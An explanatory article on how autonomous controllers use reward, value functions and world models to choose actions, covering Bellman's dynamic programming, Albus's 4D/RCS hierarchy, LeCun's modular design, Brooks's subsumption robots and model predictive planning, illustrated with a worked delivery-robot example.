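# Value functions and learning in autonomous control systems: how a machine weighs outcomes when choosing what to do

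## How a controller chooses by predicting and scoring outcomes

An autonomous control system is a machine that selects its own actions to pursue a goal people have set for it. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars, the controllers that run chemical plants, and language-model programs that carry out tasks on a computer. In many of these systems, the controller generates several possible next actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores those outcomes, and carries out the action with the best score. It then observes what happened and repeats the process.

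A controller that scores only the immediate result of an action will sometimes choose badly, because an action can bring a high reward in the next minute and leave the machine stuck for the rest of the day. The usual remedy is a value function, which estimates the total reward the machine can expect from a given situation onward. The American mathematician Richard Bellman worked out the theory in the early 1950s under the name dynamic programming, and his central equation still defines the quantity a value function estimates.

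Several disciplines arrived at much the same machine but named its parts differently. Sutton (2022), a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of machines that learn from reward by trial and error), identifies the common parts as perception, decision-making, internal evaluation and a world model. The term "behaviour generator", for the part that proposes and selects actions, goes back to Albus's *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (1991), which describes an architecture with four such parts. Yann LeCun's 2022 design also puts a predictive world model at the centre.

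### Once round the loop

The loop starts when a robot's sensors produce an observation, such as a camera image or a voltage reading. The controller needs to know the *state*, which is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, and an observation rarely captures all of it. For example, the voltage at a battery's terminals is an observation, while the charge left in the battery is part of the state. Zhao (2025) makes the same distinction in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, and adds that when the environment hides part of its state, the machine has to infer it from its past observations and actions.

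Updating the state is therefore a separate step. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the general form. The machine keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in, and revises those probabilities with each new observation. A robot that reads a low voltage while climbing a ramp should raise its probability that the battery is nearly empty, but not to certainty, because heavy load also lowers voltage.

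A *world model* predicts what will follow from an action, and it also estimates the present state. People tend to overlook the estimate, but if it is wrong, the prediction will be wrong too, even if the model predicts the effects of actions perfectly.

Next the *behaviour generator* proposes courses of action. An *action* can be as small as a motor voltage or as large as "deliver the parcel to the third floor", depending on the level the designer chooses. The world model predicts the result of each proposal, the controller scores the predictions, and the behaviour generator carries out the best-scoring proposal, or often only the first part of it. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) examines planners that work from camera images. These planners score each sequence of actions by how close its predicted outcome is to a picture of the goal, execute the first part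 of the best sequence, observe the result and plan again. Replanning matters because events can make a prediction wrong, such as a person stepping into the corridor or a wheel slipping.

The standard mathematics simplifies some of this. It treats time as a series of separate steps and, as Zhao points out, assumes that the environment doesn't change while the machine is choosing and that the rules of the environment stay the same over time. Neither assumption is quite true for a robot in a building, but the simplifications make the logic of scoring much easier to see, and engineers can relax them later.

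### Reward and value

A *reward* is a number attached to a single step or outcome. For example, a completed delivery might earn 10 and a collision −50. Control engineers usually minimise costs instead, which are rewards with the sign reversed. People choose the numbers in both cases. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this arrangement the standard model of the field, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it.

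The reward is what a single step is worth, while the *value* of a state is the total reward the machine can expect to collect from that state on. A charging dock may give no reward and still have a high value, because a robot that leaves it with a full battery goes on to collect a lot of reward. Designers choose the rewards. Those rewards, the behaviour of the environment and the machine's own way of acting then determine the values, which designers can only calculate or estimate.

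The sum of rewards over an unlimited future can be infinite. Controllers usually avoid this by using a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes now, 9 if it comes one step later, and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. A reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to 10.

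The discount factor is also, strictly speaking, part of the machine's objective. Zhao gives the example of a navigation task with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a machine that takes a roundabout route scores as well as one that goes straight there, provided that both arrive. With discounting, each extra step lowers the score. In practice, engineers often lower the discount factor to make learning more stable, and Zhao observes that this makes it harder to distinguish a statement of what people want from a setting that makes the software work.

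The last term is *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state. A policy can be stored as a table or computed by a long search at every step. Values always depend on a policy, since the reward a robot can expect when its battery is half empty depends on what it will do next.

### A delivery robot with two battery levels

A small example shows that the action with the higher immediate reward can have the lower long-term value. A robot delivers parcels, and its battery is either High or Low. At each step it can deliver or recharge. The discount factor is 0.9.

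| Battery | Action | Probability | Reward | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Deliver | 1 | 10 | Low |
| High | Recharge | 1 | 0 | High |
| Low | Deliver, and succeed | 0.7 | 10 | Low |
| Low | Deliver, and get stranded | 0.3 | −20 | High |
| Low | Recharge | 1 | −1 | High |

A stranded robot ends up at High because somebody has to fetch it and charge it, and the −20 accounts for that inconvenience. The table is the robot's world model. In this example, the model is exactly right and the robot knows its battery level for certain, but real systems have neither an exact model nor certain knowledge of their own state.

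At Low, delivering brings a reward of 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, which averages 7 − 6 = 1. Recharging brings −1. A controller that compared only immediate rewards would therefore deliver.

### The Bellman equation

Bellman met problems of this type at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation then working for the US Air Force, where a colleague suggested in the summer of 1949 that he look into "multistage decision processes". Dreyfus (2002), in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, reprints his own account. "Programming" meant planning. Bellman says he chose the name partly to hide the mathematics from a Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, who could not bear the word "research". (Wilson took office only in 1953, so the story cannot be quite right.)

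To solve a multistage problem, a controller needs only a rule that gives the right decision for whatever state the system is in now, without settling today what to do at step nine. The more obvious method is to list every possible sequence of decisions and compare the totals, but Bellman (1954) argued in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* that this demands far too much information. Ten steps with two choices each already give 1,024 sequences. When chance is involved, a sequence fixed in advance also cannot respond to events such as a stranding at step four.

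He got such a rule from what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the decisions after it must be the best ones for the state it led to. So the value of a state under the best policy equals the best available total of the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the state that comes next, averaged over chance. In symbols:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) × [ r + γ V(s′) ]

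Here s is the present state, a an action, r the reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The term p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s produces that reward and that next state, and the sum runs over all the possible results. The equation has V on both sides, which looks circular. It is really a set of simultaneous equations, one for each state. For the robot there are two:

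V(High) = the larger of 10 + 0.9 V(Low) and 0 + 0.9 V(High)

V(Low) = the larger of 0.7 × [10 + 0.9 V(Low)] + 0.3 × [−20 + 0.9 V(High)] and −1 + 0.9 V(High)

In each line the first option is delivering and the second is recharging. We can guess which option has the higher value in each state, solve the equations, and then check the guess. Suppose the robot should deliver at High and recharge at Low. Then V(High) = 10 + 0.9 V(Low) and V(Low) = −1 + 0.9 V(High). Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(High) = 9.1 + 0.81 V(High), so V(High) = 9.1 ÷ 0.19 = 47.9, and V(Low) = 42.1.

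The guesses hold if the other action in each state is worth less. Recharging at High would be worth 0.9 × 47.9 = 43.1, less than 47.9. Delivering at Low would be worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 42.1 + 0.3 × 47.9) = 40.5, less than 42.1. Both guesses are therefore correct, and because the discount factor is below 1, there is no other solution.

With only two states it is also possible to work out every policy in full:

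| Policy | Value at High | Value at Low |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver at High, recharge at Low | 47.9 | 42.1 |
| Always deliver | 36.2 | 29.1 |
| Recharge at High, deliver at Low | 0 | 2.7 |
| Always recharge | 0 | −1 |

One policy is best from both starting points. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy, a fixed rule that does at least as well as any other rule from every state.

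Listing every policy soon becomes impractical, since twenty states with two actions each allow more than a million policies. Bellman's alternative was successive approximation, which starts with a guess for the values, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation, and takes the result as the next guess. Starting from zero, the robot's values at High and Low become 10 and 1, then 10.9 and 8, and continue to rise towards 47.9 and 42.1. Each round cuts the largest possible error by at least a tenth, so about sixty rounds bring both values within 0.1 of the answer. But every round has to visit every state, which is impractical for a robot that sees through a camera, so larger systems estimate their values from experience.

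### What the value function adds

At Low, delivering has the higher immediate reward (1 versus −1), but recharging has the higher total value (42.1 versus 40.5), entirely because of where each action leaves the robot. Recharging always leads to High, while delivering leads there only when the robot gets stranded, which happens three times in ten. Recharging therefore raises the chance of being at High by 0.7, and being at High is worth 5.8 more than being at Low. Discounted by one step, that advantage is about 3.6. Subtracting the 2 points of immediate reward the robot gives up leaves recharging ahead by about 1.6.

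That margin is small because 40.5 is the value of delivering only once at Low and choosing well afterwards. A controller that scores by immediate reward repeats the mistake every time the battery runs down, so its values are those in the "always deliver" row. Its value at Low is 29.1 instead of 42.1, a loss of nearly a third.

Even with the rewards in the table fixed, the right choice also depends on the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. At a factor of 0, only the present step matters, and the robot should deliver at Low. Recharging becomes the better choice once the factor passes about 0.35.

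The value function summarizes the future rewards expected from each state in one number. If these values are correct, the controller needs to look only one step ahead. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, then chooses the action with the highest total. It doesn't have to simulate the next fifty deliveries, because the values of High and Low already account for them.

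Rules that use only immediate quantities sometimes work. In one of Bellman's examples, a delicate machine can work either of two gold mines. Each time it is used, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the mine's remaining gold or breaks permanently. The chance of a breakdown acts much like a discount factor, since gold planned for later counts only if the machine survives to dig it. The best policy is to send the machine wherever the immediate expected gain is largest relative to the immediate expected loss. Bellman warned that this rule fails in more complicated problems, and cited a counterexample by Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro. Proving that such a rule is safe to use generally requires solving the full problem first.

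*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on tasks much larger than the robot's, using a small language model that did household chores in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. The only reward is 1 for finishing the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise. Rewards are not discounted, so the value of a state is the probability of eventual success. When the chore is to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet, washing the plate earns nothing, but putting it away dirty ruins the attempt.

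At each step the language model proposed four actions. When the program took the most common proposal, it finished 56.9% of 274 test games. In the next tests, the program tried each distinct proposal for one step in a copy of the game. Picking an action that immediately completed the task, and otherwise taking the most common proposal, raised success to 59.5%, which is roughly what looking at immediate reward can achieve. Picking the action whose next state had the highest value raised it to 70.4%. When a learned world model replaced the copy of the game, so that the program had to predict each result before acting, success was 66.4%.

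The values in this experiment came from a *critic*, a fairly rough value function learned from experience. Gao and colleagues compared its rankings of 195 pairs of actions with the results of playing on from each action. The critic ranked the better action first in only 57% of the pairs, but it had given both actions similar scores in most of the pairs. Of the 12 pairs where one action led to success in all three trial continuations and the other in none, the critic ranked 11 correctly.

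## Deciding which parts to build separately

An engineer can write or train separate programs to estimate the state, predict outcomes, score them and choose an action, then define the messages between those programs. Alternatively, the engineer can train a single neural network that turns camera images directly into motor commands. The choice affects how quickly the machine reacts and how much work its owners must do to change its behavior.

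Engineers call this choosing an *architecture*. Albus and Meystel (1997), in *Behavior Generation in Intelligent Systems*, distinguish it from choosing an algorithm, since an architecture can use many different algorithms, which can also work in other architectures. For example, designers can replace a planner's search method without changing the rest of the machine. Some common complaints about controllers built from separate parts are about the search method rather than the division into parts.

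### Albus's four parts

James Albus developed his architecture at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where he worked on robots. In it, *sensory processing* turns raw readings into recognised objects and events. *World modelling* keeps the best current estimate of the world and simulates the results of possible actions. *Value judgment* computes the costs, risks and benefits of the present situation and predicted ones. *Behaviour generation* proposes plans, selects one and carries it out. Sensory processing and world modelling make up the world model in the broad sense.

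Albus also specifies what each part sends to the others. After a delivery robot drops off a parcel, for example, sensory processing compares the new readings with those the world model predicted. If the battery voltage is lower than predicted, sensory processing sends the difference to the world model, which lowers its estimate of the remaining charge.

Behaviour generation then requests the current estimate (a "What is?" query, in Albus's terms) and plans from it, for example to deliver one more parcel and then recharge. It sends this plan as a "What if?" query to the world model, which simulates it and passes the predicted results to value judgment. Value judgment scores the results and returns the score to behaviour generation. The modules evaluate a second plan, to recharge first, in the same way, and behaviour generation adopts whichever plan scored higher.

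Behaviour generation proposes all the plans and value judgment computes all the scores, so designers can rewrite either one without changing the other, provided that the messages between them keep their format. Value judgment also attaches scores to things in the world model. If it marks a staircase as dangerous, for example, the planner can steer around the staircase without evaluating it again each time.

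Albus separates the planner from an *executor* within behaviour generation. At every clock tick, the executor compares the present state with the plan's current subgoal and issues a command that reduces the difference. If a step fails, the executor switches within one tick to an emergency action prepared in advance, while the planner works on a new plan. For example, a robot with a jammed wheel first stops and then replans.

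The planner may search through possible actions or look up a ready-made plan for the situation. Albus thought success at complex tasks usually depends more on stored knowledge of the task than on clever planning. His example is cooking, where people follow recipes and seldom work out how to make a dish from the ingredients.

### The value judgment formula

Albus writes value judgment as a function:

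E = V(S)

S is a list of numbers that describe the situation, including the condition of the machine itself. E is a list of evaluations, so one situation can have separate scores for danger, need and expected success. When time matters, he gives each evaluation the form

eⱼ(t + dt) = (k d/dt + 1) Σᵢ wᵢⱼ sᵢ(t)

Here sᵢ is one of the inputs, wᵢⱼ is the weight of that input in evaluation j, and d/dt means "rate of change". The constant k sets how much the rate of change counts. If k is 0, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. Two machines with the same inputs but different weights will evaluate the same situation differently.

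For example, suppose a robot's battery gauge runs from 0 to 1, the gauge has a weight of 10, and k is 20 minutes. If the gauge is steady at 0.2, the evaluation is 10 × 0.2 = 2. If the robot is on its dock and gaining 0.01 a minute, the evaluation is 10 × (0.2 + 20 × 0.01) = 4. If it is driving and losing 0.01 a minute, the evaluation is 0.

Albus included the rate of change largely because animals find escape from pain rewarding while the pain fades. Faster relief makes the reward more intense but briefer. In a machine, the term can have odd effects. A plan that ends with the battery at 0.9 and still charging scores 10 × (0.9 + 0.2) = 11, while a plan that ends with a full battery scores only 10.

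V(S) scores the conditions at one moment and doesn't add up future rewards, so it is closer to a reward than to a value function in Bellman's sense. Foresight comes mostly from the world model, which simulates a plan so that value judgment can score the state where it ends. Some inputs also depend on predictions. Albus's "hope", for instance, is a positive number that appears when the world model predicts a success.

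What happens after the simulated plan ends counts only if an input in S represents it. Battery charge is the obvious example, and a designer could give it a weight. For the two-level delivery robot, the correct bonus for ending a plan at High instead of Low is 5.8 points, the difference between the two levels' values in the Bellman equation. A designer is unlikely to guess that figure without solving the equation.

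### Longer plans at higher levels

The number of possible plans multiplies with every added step, so Albus limited each planner to roughly ten steps and arranged the planners in levels. Each step in a high-level plan becomes a goal for the level below, and the planning horizon grows about tenfold with each level up.

Albus's second reason came from control theory, where nested feedback loops tend to become unstable unless their speeds differ by about a factor of ten. He calls this a theorem, but he uses that word for statements he believes someone could demonstrate, and he proves few of them. It is better to treat it as a rule of thumb from people who had built such machines.

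They had built quite a few. NIST's *Real-time Control System* (RCS) began with laboratory robots in the mid-1970s, moved to an experimental factory in the early 1980s, and later controlled undersea vehicles. The version for the US Army's unmanned ground vehicles, 4D/RCS, added a German method for interpreting moving camera images. Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002), in *4D/RCS*, give these figures for a planned battalion of manned and unmanned vehicles:

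| Level | What it coordinates | Plans ahead | Replans about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | Individual actuators, such as a steering motor | 50 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| Primitive | Groups of actuators | 500 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds |
| Subsystem | One function, such as driving around obstacles | 5 seconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Vehicle | All the subsystems of a vehicle | 1 minute | 5 seconds |
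| Section | Several vehicles | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Platoon | 10 or more vehicles | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| Company | 40 or more vehicles | 5 hours | 25 minutes |
| Battalion | 160 or more vehicles | 24 hours | 2 hours |

The planning horizon grows tenfold between layers at the bottom and only about fivefold near the top. Using layers still greatly reduces the number of steps to plan, since a single planner covering 24 hours in 5-millisecond steps would have to plan about 17 million of them.

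Each level has its own version of the four parts, with a world model at a matching scale. The primitive level's map covers 5 metres at a resolution of 4 centimetres, while the vehicle level's map covers 500 metres at a resolution of 4 metres. Each vehicle also carries copies of the levels above it, so if it loses radio contact, it can estimate what its section or platoon would have ordered and continue.

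Much of this hierarchy was designed but not built. Albus reported in *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) that the Army's experimental Demo III vehicles had more or less complete planning, world modelling and value judgment at three levels, but only partly finished sensory processing, at two levels. The vehicles regularly drove more than a kilometre through woods, tall grass and fallen trees without human help.

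*Autonomous Mobility for the Demo III Experimental Unmanned Vehicles* (Lacaze, Murphy and DelGiono, 2002) reports that soldiers also tried out the vehicles in scouting exercises. The soldiers gave high-level commands, and the vehicles chose their own routes, speeds and camera directions. This is good evidence that the lower levels of control worked on difficult ground, but it is little evidence about the upper levels, where a planner would have to weigh one mission against another.

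### LeCun's proposal

Three decades after Albus, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed a similar division in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), with neural networks as the parts. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), a set of lecture notes, summarises the design. A *perception* module estimates the present state, an *actor* proposes sequences of actions, and a *world model* predicts where they lead. A *cost* module scores the predictions, a *short-term memory* stores past states with their costs, and a *configurator* sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

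The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost*, which training can't alter, computes immediate "discomfort". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the machine and a breach of built-in limits on behaviour as examples. The *critic* is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. Researchers dispute whether a fixed intrinsic cost would be enough to keep such a machine's behaviour acceptable.

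| Job | Albus (1991) | LeCun (2022) | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the present state | Sensory processing, which updates the world model | Perception | Albus stores the estimate in the world model |
| Predict results of actions | World modelling | World model | LeCun's model learns from data; engineers wrote most of the models in RCS |
| Remember | Database inside the world model | Short-term memory | LeCun's memory stores costs alongside states |
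| Score a situation now | Value judgment | Intrinsic cost | Albus allows learning to change the weights; LeCun fixes the cost |
| Estimate later costs | No separate part | Critic | Albus relies on simulation and on inputs such as hope |
| Propose and select actions | Behaviour generation | Actor | LeCun's actor can use gradients to improve a plan |
| Set up the machine for a task | Commands from the level above | Configurator | LeCun gives the job to one module |

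The critic is the most important addition. Albus's planners had to simulate far enough ahead for the consequences to show up, or rely on a designer's choice of inputs. A critic can learn that a low battery leads to trouble and give that state a poor score straight away.

The gradients in the table show how a small change in each input would change a module's output. A computer can calculate them because every module in LeCun's design is *differentiable*. The computer can then start from the predicted cost and work backwards to find how to adjust each planned action, instead of only comparing finished proposals. This suits quantities such as steering angles, but it helps less with a choice between delivering and recharging, because there is nothing halfway between them.

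Dawid and LeCun compare the whole cycle to *model predictive control*, an established engineering method in which a controller uses a model to optimise a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and repeats. They say the key difference is that LeCun's machine learns its model. They also contrast the cycle with reinforcement learning, because the machine has access to its cost function and can predict the cost of an action without taking it.

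### Brooks's robots without a central model

In 1986, while Albus was refining his hierarchy, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed doing without a central world model. His *subsumption architecture* builds a robot from layers of behaviour. The lowest layer might keep the robot from hitting objects, the next make it wander, and the third make it explore. Each layer reads the sensors independently, and all run at once. A higher layer takes control by blocking a lower layer's signals or replacing them with its own.

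Brooks divided his controllers by behaviour. Each layer ran from sensor to motor, and no part predicted or evaluated for the others. He could build the lowest layer, debug it on a real robot and then add the next. Robots built this way included Genghis, a six-legged walker, and Herbert, which collected empty soda cans.

The approach was partly a reaction to robots that spent a long time planning in a model of a room that had meanwhile changed. A reactive robot has no elaborate model to go out of date, but it also has little memory. Albus and colleagues, who backed a rival approach, complain that such designs respond only to immediate sensor readings and don't use earlier readings or prior knowledge such as a map. This is a little harsh, because Brooks's layers could hold some internal state, but a purely reactive robot has no record of a pedestrian who has stepped behind a pillar.

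Two layers would be enough for the delivery robot to match the best policy. The lower layer delivers parcels, and the upper one takes over and drives to the dock whenever the battery is Low. The robot doesn't need to predict or score outcomes itself, because a designer did the calculation beforehand. If the penalty for getting stranded changes, someone has to redo the calculation and rewrite the rule.

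The two camps' designs were also more alike than their diagrams suggest. Albus's executors react to sensor readings on every cycle, and 4D/RCS has such reactive loops at every level. The planners update the goals that the executors pursue, so a slow planner doesn't have to delay an emergency stop.

### One network for everything

A learned policy also goes straight from observation to action, but its rules come from training. Engineers train a neural network by trial and error, or on recordings of a skilled operator, until it produces suitable actions. The network may well contain knowledge about how the world behaves. In 1991, Albus distinguished explicit knowledge, such as maps and lists, from this kind of implicit knowledge, which is built into the connections of a brain or computer. Implicit knowledge can guide actions well, but engineers can't easily extract it for another use.

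In many language-model agents, a single network reads the instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes the next action. It may first list several options, describe the likely result of each and recommend one. The resulting text resembles Albus's loop of proposal, simulation and evaluation, but because one network produces all of it, the same error can affect both the prediction and the evaluation. If the network has wrongly learned that a certain door is always unlocked, it may propose a route through that door, predict success and approve the plan.

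Engineers can add separate parts to a language-model agent. Gao and colleagues gave a small language model for household tasks a learned world model and a critic, and its success rate rose. This shows that other parts can improve on one network's first choice, though a larger language model might have gained less.

### What a separate objective saves

The best argument for separating the world model from the rewards is that objectives change. A parcel's destination changes, electricity becomes more expensive, or a building manager decides that a stranded robot is a bigger nuisance than anyone had thought. None of this changes how batteries or corridors behave, so a controller with a separate world model can keep the model and plan again with the new rewards. A stored policy mixes the old objective with everything else, so engineers usually have to retrain it.

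The delivery robot shows how this works, along with a catch. Suppose that getting stranded originally cost nothing, because a passing employee always brought the robot back. Delivering at Low then averages 7 points, and the best policy is always to deliver. The values are 78.7 at High and 76.4 at Low. Now the building manager sets the reward for stranding at −20, as in the original example. The probabilities stay the same. Four controllers with the battery at Low would respond as follows:

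| Controller | Score for delivering | Score for recharging | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored policy from before the change | None computed | None computed | Deliver |
| New rewards, old critic, one step ahead | 70.4 | 69.9 | Deliver |
| New rewards, old critic, two steps ahead | 66.6 | 69.9 | Recharge |
| New rewards, all values recalculated | 40.5 | 42.1 | Recharge |

The stored policy keeps delivering, which is now the wrong choice. Recalculating every value gives the right answer without any new experience, because the world model was already correct. In the second row, the controller has the new rewards and a perfect world model but still delivers, because its critic was trained when stranding carried no penalty. Looking one step further ahead corrects the choice here. In general, replanning alone can handle a changed objective if the controller recalculates its values or looks far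 enough ahead to outweigh the old ones.

Language-model agents complicate this comparison, since people can change an agent's instructions with one sentence. An agent told to avoid getting stranded may recharge more often without any retraining. But training has also built preferences into the network, and nobody can look up how much weight it gives the new instruction.

Separate parts are also easier to inspect. In 4D/RCS, an operator can connect to any part at any level, read the estimated state, look at a planned route before the vehicle takes it, and change the priorities. When results differ from the plan, engineers can check whether the prediction or the scoring was wrong. Albus and colleagues add that, in large projects, fixed interfaces let different teams develop components and upgrade them later.

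How much an inspector can learn about a system depends on the messages its parts exchange. The parts in Albus's design exchanged maps, lists of objects and numerical scores, which people can read. Neural networks often exchange long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. An engineer can still test such a module by itself, but may learn very little from reading its output.

### What division costs

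The main drawback of building the parts separately is the extra computation. A planner that compares 1,000 plans of ten steps each has to make 10,000 predictions before it acts, then repeat much of that work when it replans. A stored policy needs only one pass through its network. The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* applies this to the idea that a machine's goals can vary independently of its abilities. It argues that interchangeable goals require more computation when the machine acts, because it has to search at every decision, while a trained policy did most of that work during training.

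Planning can take too long for a fast machine. Albus calculated that a real-time planner has to search to its horizon about ten times faster than events unfold. At the servo level of 4D/RCS, the planner therefore has 5 milliseconds to plan the next 50. Plans at that level are very simple, such as a smooth curve for a single motor.

Fixed messages between parts can also lose information. If the designers of a world model leave out whether the floor is wet, value judgment can't take it into account, even if the camera picture clearly shows a puddle. A single network trained from picture to action might learn to slow down when the floor is shiny, even if nobody had thought about wet floors. LeCun's design reduces this problem because training can adjust what one module passes to another, but the modules then become harder to develop independently.

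Neither drawback rules out division altogether. A separate planner doesn't have to search every time, as Albus's stored plans show, and a controller can use different methods at different speeds. For the delivery robot, it makes sense to let a simple reflex stop the wheels when something blocks the way. The choice between another parcel and the charging dock comes up only a few times an hour, and with two battery levels and two actions, a computer can work out the best choice almost instantly.

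## Choosing a plan and valuing what lies beyond it

The delivery robot has only two actions, so its behaviour generator can compare both every time. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so no computer can simulate them all. A practical planner therefore simulates only some plans, each for a limited number of steps. It needs a way to find good candidates and a way to score the situation in which each simulation ends.

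### Model predictive control

Most planners of this kind use model predictive control. At every step, the controller searches for the sequence of H actions with the highest predicted score, carries out the first action and plans again. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to the 1960s and 1970s and the name to the control of chemical plants.

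H is the planning horizon. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, define the score of a sequence as

J = Σ γᵗ rₜ + γᴴ V̂(z)

The sum runs over the H simulated steps, from t = 0 to H − 1, and rₜ is the reward the world model predicts for step t. The state predicted at the end of the plan is z, and V̂ is the controller's estimate of the value function. The last term, the *terminal value*, stands for all the reward after the plan ends. When chance affects the results, the planner averages J over the possible outcomes.

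The controller discards the rest of the plan, although many planners use the leftover actions as the starting guess for the next search.

Engineers can also set hard limits, such as a minimum battery charge, and have the robot reject any plan that breaks one. But the robot may reach a state where every plan breaks a limit. Bertsekas describes two remedies. Engineers can work out in advance which states are safe to enter, or they can replace the limit with a penalty.

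### Longer horizons and terminal values

Without a terminal value, a planner scores each plan as if nothing happened after its last step. The table shows the best score available after each first action when the delivery robot starts at Low and plans without a terminal value.

| Steps planned | Deliver first | Recharge first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Deliver |
| 2 | 4.33 | 8 | Recharge |
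| 3 | 8.98 | 8.81 | Deliver |
| 4 | 11.30 | 14.48 | Recharge |
| 5 | 15.01 | 15.28 | Recharge |

One-step planning makes the mistake of comparing only immediate rewards. Adding a second step corrects it, but adding a third brings it back. A robot that starts a three-step plan with a delivery will usually recharge next and finish with a 10-point delivery from a full battery. That delivery leaves the battery Low again, but the planner ignores everything after the last step. With four or more steps, the planner always chooses to recharge first.

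A correct terminal value removes the problem. If the planner adds 47.9 for ending at High and 42.1 for ending at Low, the values in every row of the table become 40.5 for delivering and 42.1 for recharging.

An inaccurate terminal value can still lead to the right action. With one-step planning at Low, delivering scores 1 + 0.9 × [0.7 V(Low) + 0.3 V(High)], and recharging scores −1 + 0.9 V(High). Recharging scores higher when V(High) − V(Low) is more than 2 ÷ 0.63, or 3.17. The true gap is 5.79, so the robot correctly recharges even if its estimate of the gap is off, as long as the estimate is above 3.17. At High, it correctly delivers as long as the estimated gap is below 11.1.

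Estimates of 8 and 3 would therefore produce the best policy, and so would 1,008 and 1,003, because adding the same number to both values raises both scores equally. Only differences in value matter when all the plans are equally long and the task continues after each of them. If one plan finishes the task, no reward follows it, and adding 1,000 to every other value would make the robot avoid finishing.

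A longer horizon and a better value function can each make up for weakness in the other. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the terminal value shrinks to 35% of its size after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty, so a planner that looks further ahead depends less on its value function and more on its world model.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) compares two ways of scoring the end of a plan. One task was TwoRoom, a simulation of two rooms joined by a doorway, and the planners looked 25 actions ahead. One score was the distance to the goal in the world model's internal representation, which can be short even when a wall stands in the way. The other was a critic's estimate of how many steps remained.

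With the goal 100 actions away, the critic raised the success rate of one search method from 13.3% to 73.0%, but with a second world model the rate fell from 52.0% to 49.3%. In another task, where an arm had to reach a position about 25 actions away, the critic lowered the success rate from 98.7% to 88.0%. A critic is most useful when the goal lies beyond the planning horizon, and an inaccurate critic can worsen a plan that already reaches the goal.

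### Tree search

A tree search starts from the current state and adds a branch for each action and each of its possible results. It repeats this from every new state until it reaches the horizon, where it scores each state with the value function. It then works backwards, giving each action the probability-weighted average of its results' scores and each earlier state the score of its best action.

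The tree contains a response to each outcome, which a fixed list of actions can't provide. In the table, delivering first in a three-step plan scores 8.98. If the robot gets stranded and somebody recharges it, the tree has it deliver next. The best fixed list that starts with delivering makes it recharge a full battery instead, and scores only 8.47. Recharging first scores 8.81 either way, so the fixed-list planner chooses to recharge, which is the better long-run choice only by luck. Controllers that search over fixed lists recover some of the lost flexibility by replanning.

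Search trees grow quickly with depth. In a game with 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 590 trillion sequences of ten moves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, examines only promising branches and uses a neural network to score the positions at the ends of those branches. Tree search works well for problems with a modest number of distinct actions and a reliable model, such as board games or the choice between delivering and recharging. It works poorly for choosing steering angles, because a designer must first divide a continuous range into separate options.

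### The cross-entropy method

For continuous actions, many planners use the *cross-entropy method*, which narrows down a random search:

1. Choose a mean and a spread for every action in the plan.
2. Draw a few hundred plans at random from around those means.
3. Simulate each plan with the world model and score it.
4. Keep the best tenth or so, and calculate their mean and spread.
5. Draw new plans from these, and repeat.

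Suppose a planner tries steering angles of −20, −5, 3, 8 and 15 degrees, and the best two are 3 and 8. The next round of samples centres on 5.5 degrees with a smaller spread. After the last round, the planner typically uses the mean. A related method, MPPI, gives every sample a weight that depends on its score instead of discarding the poor ones.

The cross-entropy method needs only scores, so it works even when nobody can calculate how the score changes with each action. However, it takes a lot of computation, and averaging good plans can produce a bad one. For example, if some good routes pass to the left of a pillar and others to the right, their mean may run into the pillar.

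*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a planner of this kind for robot arms. Its world model learned from internet video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To choose a movement, the planner samples 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds. It scores a candidate higher the closer its predicted result is to a picture of the goal, comparing the model's representations of the two. Planning each action takes 16 seconds on one graphics card.

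The planner controlled robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training recordings. It picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a stored policy trained by imitation, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Just grasping the box was harder, and the planner succeeded in 25% of trials and Octo in none. Each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, so small differences mean little, but the gap on picking and placing is large.

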